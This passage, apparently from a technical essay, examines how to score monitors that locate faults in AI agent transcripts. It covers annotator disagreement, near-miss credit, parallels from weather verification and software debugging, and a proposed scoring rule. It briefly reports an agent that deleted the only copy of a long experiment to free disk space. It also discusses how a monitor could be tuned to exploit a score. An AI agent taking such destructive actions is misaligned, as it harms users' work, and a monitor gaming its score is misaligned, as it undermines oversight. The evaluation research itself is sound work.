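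The measurement has limits too. With as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, noise can easily hide a real drop of 0.1 in the chance of success. The method also compares each action with what the agent would usually do, not with a correct action. If the agent makes the same mistake in nine attempts out of ten, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and can't fall much further. An annotator could be right about such a step even though the curve barely moves.

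The shape of the curves is harder to dismiss, because in 30 of the 47 runs no single step accounted for half of the total loss. The agent's prospects declined over several steps, so two annotators who chose different steps could both be partly right. Even the full measurement procedure couldn't reliably identify a single step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating it, it found the step with the largest loss in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%.

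### Accepting more than one label

If several answers are defensible, a benchmark can keep all of them. Suppose two annotators place the fault at step 40 and a third places it at step 90. The table compares three ways to score a single flag.

| Flag | Within five steps of the majority label | Matches any label | Share of annotators who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Step 43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
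| Step 90 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The window allows for small differences in position, and the other two rules allow for disagreement about which event is the fault. A benchmark could combine them by giving each flag credit equal to the share of annotators whose label is within a few steps of it. Step 43 would then earn 0.67, and step 90 would still earn 0.33.

Accepting an answer that matches any annotator's label is the most generous rule, but it counts a careless label as much as one that everyone supports. It also makes a random guess more likely to be right. If three annotators choose three different steps in a ten-step run, a random guess is right 30% of the time instead of 10%, so the positional baseline has to be recalculated.

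Weighting by support avoids treating all labels equally, but it lowers the maximum score. In LongRCA's runs with two annotators, a monitor that always named one of their choices would earn full credit in about 40% of runs and half credit in the rest, for an average of about 70%. The resampling test gives RCTA's score under this rule, because averaging over randomly chosen annotators is the same as weighting by support. RCTA scored 23.5%, about a third of the maximum.

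MP-Bench applies the same idea to a ranked list. Each model reads a run three times, and the benchmark ranks the steps by how often the model named them. It compares this ranking with the experts' ranking using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a score from search engine research. In the simpler version, the step in position i scores the share of experts who marked it, divided by log₂(i + 1). The benchmark then divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking.

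Suppose all three experts mark step 40, two mark step 90 and one marks step 12. A monitor that names only step 40 scores 0.63. One that ranks step 90 first and step 40 second scores 0.82, and one that names only step 41 scores 0. Adding wrong steps at the end of the list never lowers the score, so nDCG needs a limit on how many steps a monitor can name. MP-Bench reports one version that counts only the first five, but its shorter runs average eight steps, so five steps cover much of a typical one. On those runs, random rankings score 0.42, slightly above o3-mini's 0.41, and GPT-5.1 scores highest at 0.81.

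In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look bad at this task by allowing only one label. Their evidence is suggestive at most. Their experiments differ from the original Who&When experiments in the labels, the score, the models and the number of attempts, so any of these could explain the better results.

### Uncertain observations in weather forecasting

Forecasters also score their predictions against imperfect observations. Weather radar estimates rainfall from reflected signals, and the estimates can be half or double the true amount even after correction with rain gauges. In *Introducing uncertainty of radar-rainfall estimates to the verification of mesoscale model precipitation*, Mittermaier (2008) allowed for underestimates by using a lower threshold for the radar than for the forecast. For example, heavy rain might be defined as more than 8 mm in the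 forecast but more than 4 mm on the radar, because a radar reading of 4 mm could mean that 8 mm had fallen. For UK forecasts from June 2004, this changed both the measured errors and skill.

The equivalent for transcripts is to accept a step as faulty when one of three annotators marks it, instead of requiring two. This allows for faults that some annotators overlooked. Like Mittermaier's method, it deals with uncertainty about whether something was serious enough to count, not about where it happened. Radar observations can be in the wrong place because wind carries rain sideways as it falls, but lowering the threshold doesn't correct for that.

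Mittermaier also mentions a more demanding option, generating many versions of the radar map with plausible errors and scoring the forecast against each. The resampling test on LongRCA does the same with annotators' labels. However, unlike rainfall, which has a true amount whatever the radar shows, a run that failed gradually may not have one true faulty step.

### Distance along dependencies

The number of steps between two labels is a poor measure of some disagreements. Suppose a planner gives a wrong instruction at step 20 and another agent carries it out at step 62. If one annotator blames the instruction and the other blames its execution, their labels are 42 steps apart even though they have found the same mistake. Some of LongRCA's disagreements about roles may be of this kind, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

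A dependency graph brings such labels closer together. AgentEval links each step to the later steps that use its output, and an AI model scores every step. If a step scores badly and so does a step it depends on, AgentEval treats the error as inherited and traces it back. If a step scores badly but none of the steps it depends on do, AgentEval names it as the root cause. Its answer matched the human label 72% of the time. Of the answers that didn't match, also 72% were one link from the labelled step.

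This result is weaker than it sounds, because the workflows average between 3.8 and 6.1 steps and are mostly linear. In a chain of n steps, a wrong step chosen at random is next to the right one with probability 2/n, which is about a third to a half at these lengths. Guo and colleagues would need longer workflows with more branches to show that dependency distance separates good monitors from bad ones.

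Dependencies can also separate steps that share an error. In LongRCA's travel-planning run, step 73 (the labelled step) and step 74 contain the same misunderstanding about nightly prices, but neither depends on the other because both come from the search result at step 72. A score that followed only direct dependencies would give no credit for a flag at step 74, while a tolerance of one step would accept it.

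Scoring by dependency distance can also reward a monitor that hasn't read the run. A planner's opening message may have links to most of the run, so a monitor that always named it would be one link from many faults. A benchmark that uses dependency distance therefore needs a baseline that always names the step with the most links.

### Scoring without a label

Shen and colleagues propose replacing the label with the measured loss. A flag at step m earns the share of the agent's lost chances that falls within k steps of it:

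credit = max(0, V(hₘ₋₁₋ₖ) − V(hₘ₊ₖ)) ÷ (V(h₀) − V(h_T))

Here h₀ is the start of the run and h_T is its end. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success and loses 10 percentage points at each of steps 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. With k = 5, a flag at step 16 covers the losses at steps 14 and 18 and earns a third of the credit, without an annotator having to decide which of the six steps was the fault.

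With k = 1, the best models scored an average of only 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a step picked at random. The choice of score also affected the ranking. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked first on agreement with other models' labels but fourth on this measure.

The method is expensive, and it works only when researchers can rebuild the state of the run at any step. Shen and colleagues could do this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The result also applies only to one agent with a fixed number of steps left, so a stronger agent restarted from the same point might have a different curve and a different fault.

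## What a near miss saves the reader

A tolerant score gives credit for a near miss because a flag close to the fault should save the reader work. How much work it saves depends on how the reader searches and what they would have done without the flag.

### Reading outward from the flag

Suppose a reader opens the 200-step transcript at the flagged step and works outward, alternating between earlier and later steps, until they reach the fault. From the near monitor's flag, they read six steps: 103, 102, 104, 101, 105 and 100. In general, the reader reads 2D steps if the flag is D steps after the fault and 2D + 1 if it is D steps before, unless they reach an end of the transcript first. Without a flag, the reader starts at step 1 and reads 100 steps.

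If a monitor names several steps, the reader checks them in order, then checks their immediate neighbours, and keeps widening the search around all of them.

| Monitor | Steps read to reach the fault | Steps saved compared with no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 99 |
| Near | 6 | 94 |
| Wide | 20 | 80 |
| Silent | 100 | 0 |
| Far | 100 | 0 |
| Last | 101 | −1 |
| Scattered | 190 | −90 |

With the far and last monitors, the reader checks about as many steps as with no flag at all, and this isn't specific to the example. If the fault is equally likely to be at any of the 200 steps, finding it takes 100.5 steps on average in any reading order. A flag that carries no information therefore neither saves nor adds reading, as long as the reader keeps going. A reader who checks ten steps around step 30, gives up and starts again at step 1 reads 110 steps. In a run with no fault, a false alarm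 can lead the reader to check all 200.

The saving also depends on where faults usually are. In the coding runs of *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error came at step 7, so a reader who starts at the beginning reads only seven steps to reach it. A reader who starts from a flag at step 11, four steps late, would read eight. In the median LongRCA run, 48 steps follow the fault, so a reader who works backwards from the end reaches it in 49. A flag has to be within about 24 steps of the fault to beat that.

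### When the reader doesn't recognise the fault

This model assumes that the reader knows the fault on seeing it. Suppose instead that they recognise it with probability q, and that after missing it they read the rest of the transcript and start again from the flag. If c is the cost in the table, the expected cost becomes:

c + 200 × (1 − q)/q

With q at one half, this adds 200 steps for every monitor. A reader now reads 201 steps with the exact monitor, 206 with the near monitor and 300 with the silent one. A near miss still saves 94 steps, but that is 31% of the reading instead of 94%, and the difference between an exact flag and a near one hardly matters.

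A reader can also stop too soon. Failed runs often contain other lasting errors, about two each in TRAJDEBUG. A reader who starts at step 103 and finds a real error at step 102 may mistake it for the fault, ending the search sooner than the model predicts but at the wrong step.

### The ideal user in software debugging

Software researchers have used nearly the same model for over twenty years to grade fault localization tools, which point programmers to code that may contain a bug. Renieris and Reiss (2003), in *Fault Localization With Nearest Neighbor Queries*, imagined an "ideal user" who starts from the places a tool reports, works outward and recognises faulty code on sight. They measure distance on a graph that links pieces of code when they share a value or when one controls whether the other runs. The score is the share of the program that the user never has to read:

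score = 1 − (code within the smallest distance that reaches a fault) ÷ (all code)

If each step of the example transcript is linked only to its neighbours, the near monitor scores 0.965, because seven steps lie within three steps of its flag. The wide monitor scores 0.80, the far monitor 0.50 and the scattered monitor 0. An empty report also scores 0 by a special rule, although a reader without a report would on average skip half the transcript. A monitor that cannot locate the fault can therefore expect a higher score from flagging a random step than from returning an empty report.

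With Renieris and Reiss's best results, the ideal user could skip more than 50% of the code on average, across a standard set of 132 programs with planted bugs. If the bug were equally likely to be anywhere, that user would also skip about half the code on average by reading it in any fixed order.

The number of statements inspected became a common measure of debugging effort, often without anyone testing whether it reflects real effort. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023), 55% of the experiments in the publications it surveyed rely on at least one of three assumptions without considering their effects. These assumptions are that the number of statements inspected measures effort, that the place where developers fixed a bug is its root cause, and that a root cause lies within a single statement.

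### What programmers do with a list of suspects

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) watched graduate students debug two Java programs, a Tetris game and a library for reading XML files. Some had a tool that ranked program statements by how suspicious they were. Among the ten strongest participants, those with the tool fixed the Tetris bug in about 9 minutes, compared with 14 for those without it. The tool gave no clear benefit on the harder XML bug.

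In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty statement for one group from 7th to 35th on the Tetris list and from 83rd to 16th on the XML list. Neither change had a significant effect, and the group with the better XML ranking was slower. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the rank may have mattered so little because a near miss was enough to lead some participants to the bug. According to the logs, four participants with the worse Tetris ranking got there through the third statement on the list, which was in the same function.

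The assumption that people recognize a fault when they see it held up poorly. Of ten participants who clicked on the faulty statement and left usable logs, only one stopped using the tool there. The others continued for ten minutes on average. Participants spent 61% of their time inspecting statements after they had seen the faulty one, so even a perfect ranking could have saved at most the other 39%. Many wanted to see the values that variables had held and an explanation of why a statement was on the list. Adding a reason to a flag might therefore help the reader more than moving it three steps closer to the fault.

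Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, got a more favourable result with 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs. They simulated two tools that each listed ten suspects. One tool placed the faulty code at random among the first five, and the other placed it among the last five. Developers took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a bug with the better list, 16 with the worse one and 26 with no list. The faulty code was about five positions lower on the worse list, so each extra suspect added roughly a minute.

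The two experiments are compatible if rank matters near the top of a list and stops mattering once people lose patience. Parnin and Orso noticed that participants turned to ordinary debugging when the first few suspects led nowhere. *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Xia and colleagues cite, found that about 74% of practitioners would call a tool successful if the fault were among its top five suspects. But results vary with the setting. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, students working on very small programs seemed to get worse at finding faults when they used such a tool.

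These numbers give some basis for choosing a tolerance. A reader willing to check five steps around a flag will reach a fault up to two steps away. One willing to check ten will reach it if the flag is up to five steps late or four steps early. Even ten may be generous, because a transcript step can take much longer to read than a line of code. Parnin and Orso also recommend counting suspects instead of quoting percentages, because 83rd place in the 4,408-line XML library is in the top 2% and still didn't help. For the same reason, a tolerance is better set in steps than as a share of the run.

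### Repairing a run from an approximate location

For each monitor, the AgentForesight restarts rescued at least ten runs in which the monitor had not flagged the exact location of the fault. This is limited evidence that an approximate location can be enough for a repair.

Scout, the small model from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, improves results by scoring several attempts at the same task and keeping the best one. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer-terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. A model trained to judge steps can therefore help choose between runs, but these results don't show how much it helps to flag a step close to the fault, because this method doesn't use the flagged location to repair anything.

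A direct test would use the same repairer and the same failed runs throughout, placing the flag at fixed distances before and after the fault. For comparison, it would also run the repairer with a random flag and with no flag.

### Early and late flags in a finished run

In the search model, a reader checks seven steps to find the fault when the flag is three steps early and six when it is three steps late, so direction barely matters. It probably does matter for real readers. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A reader who opens a transcript just after the fault will therefore often find something wrong and can follow it back, while one who opens it just before the fault finds sound steps and may dismiss the flag.

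A late flag may lead the reader to repair the symptom instead of the cause. Several of Parnin and Orso's participants, all working without the tool, repaired the symptom of the Tetris bug. The cause was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can turn, but they changed the code that rotated the pieces, which hid the failure.

A symptom can appear long after its cause, so a small gain in accuracy may not be enough for an impatient reader to find the fault. The statistical method in *Error Trace Regression* (2026) reduces the median location error by 4.1 steps, which would save about eight steps of reading. That would be enough if the error fell from six steps to two, but not if it fell from 60 to 56.

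A reader who knows whether a monitor tends to flag early or late can search in only one direction. If its flags usually come late, reading backwards from step 103 takes four steps instead of the six needed to search both ways, and the saving approaches half as the flag gets further from the fault.

### Alarms that come too late

A live alarm has two positions, the step when it goes off and the step it marks as the fault. If the fault is at step 100, an alarm that goes off at step 103 and marks step 100 has located it exactly, but it is three steps late for anyone who wanted to stop the agent.

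*Locating Hidden Failures* describes a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. An alarm one step before the deletion could have saved weeks of computation, but an alarm one step after it could only have helped the reader explain the loss.

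If an unnecessary stop wastes five minutes and the lost work would take 40 hours to redo, stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 5/2,400, or about 0.2%. A monitor for actions that risk such a loss should therefore raise an alarm even when the estimated probability of the loss is low.

Many mistakes leave time to recover. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a system that looks for the first error from which a run can't recover. A late alarm is still useful until the run can no longer recover, so its credit should fall to zero at that point instead of after a fixed number of steps. But in over half of the runs in *Failure as a Process*, that point was within two steps of the decisive error.

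Some scores for time series already treat the two sides of a fault differently. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta benchmark, which places a window around each anomaly and counts only the first alarm inside it, giving more credit the earlier that alarm comes. With a window of ten steps on either side of a fault at step 100, an alarm at step 91 would score higher than one at step 100. That order makes sense when the goal is to prevent the fault, but when the goal is to find it in a finished run, the alarm at step 100 should score higher.

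Other scores let the user choose which part of a long anomaly matters most. A score for a cancer test would reward detection near the start, and one for an emergency brake would reward detection in the middle. This helps with faults that last many steps, but not with one-step faults, which have no start or middle to choose between.

### Warnings that narrowly missed

Barnes and colleagues (2007) argued that the usual way of counting false alarms is unfair to weather forecasters because it gives no credit for a near miss. A warning counts as a false alarm whether a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or the sky stays clear. They also questioned the common belief that false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

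American tornado records from 1986 to 2004 support that belief. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But the ratio counts close calls as false alarms, so it can't show whether close calls damage trust as much as other false alarms do.

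If a monitor sends a reader to step 103 of a transcript and the fault is at step 100, the reader finds it three steps back and has no reason to distrust the monitor. Being sent to step 30 would give them one. Some of Parnin and Orso's participants gave up on the tool after too many false leads on the XML bug.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also cites evidence that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. The best method on LongRCA is far less reliable than that, so its readers could easily make this mistake.

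### Location as a training signal

A training program can also use a fault's location. Reinforcement learning improves an agent by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success, but a reward at the end doesn't show which step caused a failure. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the agent diagnose its own attempts and quote the faulty step as evidence. Their method, FAULT, checks each quotation, estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, and then penalizes the diagnosed steps.

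The test of whether the penalties fell in the right place used 300 failed attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulator, each 30 steps long. A separate AI model marked the decisive error in each attempt without seeing the penalties. The table shows how often the largest penalty fell on or next to that step. GiGPO is a rival method that compares attempts passing through the same situation, tested on 300 failed attempts of its own.

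| Method | Within one step | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 34.1% | 27.3% |
| GiGPO | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| Random step | 9.9% | 3.3% |

Counting near misses adds about seven points for FAULT, five for GiGPO and seven for a random step. FAULT's lead therefore comes almost entirely from exact hits, and its near misses are about as common as chance would produce. GiGPO's largest penalty typically falls five steps after the marked error. The labels are also uncertain. When the researchers had 48 attempts relabelled, the old and new labels were within one step of each other only 75% of the time.

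Agents trained with FAULT also did better, completing 91.0% of new household tasks, compared with 80.6% for agents trained with GiGPO from the same starting model. At the start of FAULT training, the agent's own diagnoses came within two steps of the reference in only 48% of cases, below the researchers' target of 60%. Rough locations may be good enough for training, but the comparison can't establish that, because FAULT also learns from groups of attempts that all failed, where GiGPO has nothing to compare.

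The version that comes closest to testing the effect of location spreads the penalty over every step, and it reached 77.6%. But Zhu and colleagues also changed the size of the penalty in that version, and one of its updates failed, so location may not explain the whole 13-point gap.

A near miss also probably helps little in training. A person who opens a transcript at step 103 can look back to the mistake at step 100, but a penalty at step 103 changes only how the agent behaves in situations like step 103. If that step merely followed from the mistake, the penalty discourages a reasonable action and does not correct the mistake.

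Closeness is more useful for training the monitor itself. Zhang and colleagues reward the AgentForesight auditor according to the distance between the step it names, k̂, and the labelled step, k*:

reward = exp(−(k̂ − k*)² ÷ 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance from the fault. If σ is 3, an answer three steps off earns 0.61 and one ten steps off earns 0.004, so training can favour the closer answer. An answer that is too early earns the same as one that is too late by the same number of steps, although the auditor is meant to stop a run before the damage spreads.

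## A set of scoring rules, tested on constructed cases

No single score described so far deals with near misses, vague flagging and guessing. Seven rules would cover these problems together:

1. Match each fault to at most one flag, and each flag to at most one fault.
2. Give a flag less credit the further it is from the fault.
3. Charge for every surplus flagged step.
4. Accept every label that annotators support.
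5. Include runs that have no fault.
6. Subtract the score of the best positional rule, graded in the same way.
7. Publish exact match beside the result.

This combination is a new proposal that nobody has tested on real monitors. No published work appears to apply a weather verification score to AI agent transcripts.

The closest precedent comes from *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which scored monitors on 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers or act in simulated homes. The monitor returns one span of steps, and its score is the larger of two numbers. One is the share of steps that the flagged and faulty spans have in common. The other is 2^−(d+1) × w, where d is the average distance between the ends of the two spans and w is the shorter length divided by the longer. On the paper's scale of 0 to 100, a flag one step from a one-step fault scores 25, and a two-step flag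 that includes the fault scores 50.

In the 200-step example, this rule gives the exact monitor 100, the near monitor 6.25 and the wide monitor 2.5, which is the right order. But credit halves with every step, so a flag three steps away scores little more than a wrong answer. The far monitor scores practically 0, the same as a monitor that gives no answer. All 270 runs contain a fault.

### A first formula

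For a run with one fault, the second and third rules give:

score = max(0, 1 − d/h) − c × surplus flagged steps

A stretch of consecutive flagged steps counts as one flag, and d is the distance from its centre to the fault. The closest flag is matched to the fault if its d is less than h, the distance at which credit falls to zero. One step of the matched flag carries no penalty. All other flagged steps are surplus, and each carries a penalty of c.

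| Monitor | h = 10, c = 0.02 | h = 10, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Near | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wide | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Scattered | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 |
| Far | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Last | −0.02 | −0.01 |

As with the earlier charge per flag, no value of c puts the wide monitor above silence and the scattered monitor below it.

The formula is also easy to exploit. If the wide monitor flagged only every other step from 81 to 119, it would have 20 separate flags, with the nearest one step from the fault. Its score at c = 0.02 would rise from 0.17 to 0.52, although the reader would still have the same area to search.

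The penalty for false alarms is also too small. In the AgentForesight test, GPT-4.1 raised alarms in 145 of the 169 fault-free runs. At 0.02 points each, the penalties would total 2.9 points, less than three exact answers earn.

### What h and c mean for the reader

Both constants describe how someone reads. In *Tolerance to Irrelevance*, De Vries, Kazai and Lalmas proposed grading video and document search by imagining a user who starts at the suggested point and gives up after a fixed time without finding anything relevant. For video, they put that time at 10 to 15 seconds. They suggested using a range of values because some people are more patient than others.

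Suppose readers of a transcript are equally likely to search any whole number of steps from 0 to h − 1 on either side of the flag. The share who reach a fault d steps away is then 1 − d/h, which is the credit in the formula.

With h = 10, the most patient reader checks 19 steps. That is generous if readers are like the practitioners who judged debugging tools by their top five suspects. If the most patient reader checked only five steps, h would be 3 and the near monitor would get no credit.

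The charge c is the effort of reading one step, as a fraction of the effort an exact flag saves. In the example, an exact flag saves about 100 steps of reading, so c is 0.01. In the median LongRCA run, an exact flag saves about 50 steps for a reader who works backwards from the end, so c is about 0.02.

A benchmark could avoid choosing c by fixing how often the flagged steps must include the fault, then preferring the monitor that flags the fewest steps. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled runs to set a threshold so that the flagged steps will include the fault in, say, 90% of new runs.

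*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) applies the method to agents. For one version, the researchers used 4,000 runs with planted errors in mathematics problems to train a small model to score each step, and kept 800 more for calibration and testing. The 90% figure holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful when the calibration errors are planted. A set that misses the fault by one step counts as a complete miss.

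### Charging for what the reader has to check

The earlier idea of a charge per covered step avoids these problems. Here it applies to every step within reach of a flag, meaning fewer than h steps away:

value = total credit − c × steps within reach

score = value of the monitor's flags ÷ value of perfect flags

Credit is still 1 − d/h, but d is now the distance from the fault to the nearest flagged step, because the charge already accounts for width. Flagging every other step therefore no longer helps. When there are several faults, the scorer uses the one-to-one matching of faults to flagged steps that gives the highest total credit.

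One flag has 19 steps within reach when h is 10. Near the ends of a transcript, the count includes imaginary steps beyond the end, so the penalty for a flag is the same wherever it is. With c = 0.01, an exact flag has a value of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, and the other values are divided by 0.81.

| Monitor | Credit | Steps within reach | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 19 | 1.00 |
| Near | 0.70 | 19 | 0.63 |
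| Wide | 1.00 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far | 0 | 19 | −0.23 |
| Last | 0 | 19 | −0.23 |
| Scattered | 0.50 | 209 | −1.96 |

Any charge between about 0.008 and 0.017 produces this order, which is the one a reader would want. At 0.02, the wide monitor scores lower than a monitor that flags nothing. That is defensible, because someone who could find the fault by reading 50 steps has little use for a flag that covers 58 steps.

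For a whole benchmark, the scorer adds up the values over all runs and divides once at the end, as with the pooled FSS. In a fault-free run, silence adds nothing and a false alarm subtracts 0.19. Raising a single flag improves a monitor's expected score only if the expected credit is more than 0.19, so a monitor should stay silent when its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and no other step nearby is likely.

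*XQDT* (2026), which checks whether a text matches the data it describes, scores error-free cases differently, giving full marks for correctly reporting no error and zero for any false alarm. That makes sense for a test of whether an error exists, but it rewards a monitor that never flags anything. On the AgentForesight test set, where 169 of 332 runs are fault-free, such a monitor would score 0.51 under this rule and 0 under the proposed score.

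### How weather researchers test a score

Weather researchers test new scores on artificial maps, where they know exactly what is wrong with each forecast. Gilleland began with extreme cases: an empty map, a full one, and maps with only one or four rainy points. Two empty maps should match perfectly, and an empty map should be the worst possible match for a full one. Gilleland also compared pairs of circles, where moving both circles to another part of the map should leave the score unchanged. In one pair, a small circle has the same centre as a much larger one. The distance between their centres is zero even though the circles differ, so that distance isn't enough to score a match.

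One of these expectations is wrong for transcripts. Gilleland wanted a comparison between an empty map and a map with a single rainy point to score almost perfectly, because the two are almost identical. In a transcript, though, a single flag may be the monitor's entire answer, and if the run has no fault, that flag is a false alarm.

Skok and Pic built a set that is closer to a transcript. It has 31 artificial situations along a line of 101 points, including single events, pairs of events, slopes, sudden steps and noise. Researchers can shift some of the events by up to 50 points, one point at a time, to see how a score responds to displacement alone.

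In one experiment, Skok and Pic measured how far a forecast event had to be displaced before the forecast scored no better than one without the event. The distance was about 15 points for all three scores they tested, including squared error. The event was a smooth bump with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the two bumps still overlapped considerably at that distance. Skok and Pic leave open what determines the distance. For the proposed score, the constants determine it. A flag d steps from the fault scores better than staying silent if 1 − d/10 is more than 0.19, which is true up to eight steps away.

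Another experiment compared three very poor forecasts. The FSS was highest, at 0.91, for a forecast with a broad step, because the high side of the step overlapped the event. The other scores ranked that forecast last. Skok and Pic note that the three have no obviously correct order, but the high FSS resembles the reward for vague flagging.

### Constructed cases for transcripts

The table applies the same approach to 200-step transcripts. Exact match and the ±5 tolerance are reported as F1 scores, so they also account for extra flags. The FSS uses a window of 21 steps, and the proposed score uses h = 10 and c = 0.01.

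| Case | Fault | Flag | Exact F1 | F1 at ±5 | FSS | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 3 | 100 | 103 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Shifted by 8 | 100 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Shifted by 12 | 100 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| Widened | 100 | 96 to 104 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Everything flagged | 100 | 1 to 200 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −1.46 |
| Extra flag | 100 | 100, 150 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
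| Two faults, one found | 60, 140 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Two faults, one flag between | 50, 58 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Fault at the end | 200 | 197 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Fault at the end, last step named | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores differ most clearly on the widened flag, which marks nine steps with the fault in the middle. This is nearly as useful to a reader as marking the exact step. The FSS gives it 0.23, less than it gives a single flag 12 steps away. The ±5 tolerance gives it full marks, the same as an exact flag. The proposed score gives it a tenth less than full marks.

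F1 and the FSS treat an extra flag and a missed fault as equally bad. The proposed score penalizes a missed fault more because the reader then has to search about 100 steps, while a wrong flag makes them read 19 steps unnecessarily.

Under the ±5 tolerance, one flag between two faults gets full marks. One-to-one matching prevents this. The opposite mistake is to count several flags on one fault as several successes. De Vries and colleagues found this mistake in the scoring of a 2001 video search competition. A system that returned one relevant clip twice and another once scored 100% precision, while a system that returned each clip once, plus an irrelevant one, scored 67%.

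The table leaves out fault-free runs because the scorer has to pool them with other runs. If a monitor finds the exact step in one run and raises a false alarm in a second, fault-free run, the pooled results match the row for the extra flag, at 0.67 under the first three scores and 0.77 under the proposed one.

In the last row, a monitor that always names the final step gets a perfect mark under every score. No distance measure can prevent this, so the sixth rule is needed to address it.

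### Subtracting what a guess would earn

INEX, a yearly evaluation of search systems, used the same linear credit when it asked systems to pick the best place to start reading in a Wikipedia article. *INEX 2007 Evaluation Measures* (Kamps, Pehcevski and colleagues, 2008) gave each answer a credit of 1 − d/n, where d was the distance in characters from the place a human assessor chose and n was 1,000 characters, about one screen of text. This turned out to be "quite lenient" because many of the best starting points were near the top of the article, so the score mostly reflected whether a system had found the right article.

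Faults in transcripts can have the same pattern. In the coding runs of *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error was at step 7, so at least half of the faults were in the first seven steps. A rule that always named step 4, without reading the transcript, would be within three steps of all of those faults and get at least 0.7 credit for each. Its average credit would be at least 0.35, which gives a proposed score of about 0.20 or more.

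The baseline should therefore be the best score that any such rule can get with the same h and c. It should include rules that flag a fixed span, such as the first ten steps, because the proposed score allows monitors to flag spans. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* comes with a script that calculates positional lift from a benchmark's labels and a monitor's answers. The script compares exact accuracies, so a benchmark would have to replace those with the proposed score.

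### Using several labels

To weight labels by their support, the scorer can average the value of the flags over the annotators' labels. In the earlier example, with two labels at step 40 and one at step 90, the perfect answer now flags both steps, because even the flag for the less popular label adds more credit (0.33) than it subtracts (0.19).

| Flags | Average credit | Value | Proposed score |
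|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 90 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 43 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

A label with less than 19% support wouldn't justify a flag of its own, so one careless annotator among six couldn't change the perfect answer.

### A monitor tuned to h

A developer who knows the constants in the proposed score can tune a monitor to them. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains its monitor with the same bell-shaped reward as AgentForesight, and a developer could use the proposed score as the reward instead.

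Such a monitor would learn to widen its flags by a predictable amount. Adding one step to the end of a flagged span lowers the score by c, but raises it by 1/h if there is a fault in the next h steps, because the span is then one step closer to it. Widening therefore raises the expected score when the probability of a fault in those steps is more than c × h, or 10% with these constants. The monitor stops when it estimates no more than a 10% chance of a fault in the next ten steps on each side.

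This isn't necessarily a problem, because a span that stops there shows how certain the monitor is, but it hides the monitor's best guess. If the monitor gives each step from 98 to 102 a 20% chance of being the fault, its expected score is 0.95 for flagging all five and 0.85 for flagging only step 100. Flagging the steps between two nearby flags adds no penalty, because those steps are already within reach.

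The monitor should therefore also name one step as its best guess, and the benchmark should grade exact match on that step alone. The two results measure different things, and a monitor can't improve its exact-match score by widening its span.

The choice of h can also change which monitor scores higher. Suppose one monitor is always five steps off, and another is exact in half of the runs and silent in the rest. The second scores 0.50 at either setting, while the first scores 0.38 with h = 10 and 0.59 with h = 20. A constant in Gilleland's score has the same effect. One pair of small rain areas is rated a fairly good match at one setting and a complete failure at another. Gilleland advises researchers to report the setting and their reasons for it. Benchmark designers should likewise report and justify h and c, fix them before seeing any results, and publish the scores at several values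 of h.

### A flag between two likely faults

Like a capped distance, the proposed score gives a monitor no advantage for pointing to a sound step between two distant candidates. Candidates that are close together are harder to handle.

Suppose a monitor must name one step, and it assigns a 60% chance of being the fault to step 96 and a 40% chance to step 104. Under linear credit, the expected score is 0.68 for naming step 96 and 0.60 for naming step 100, so the monitor does best by naming the more likely fault. A bell-shaped reward like the one in AgenTracer can reverse that choice, because it falls very little within the first few steps of the fault. With σ = 5, the expected score is 0.71 for step 96 and 0.73 for step 100, even though the monitor assigns step 100 no chance of being the fault.

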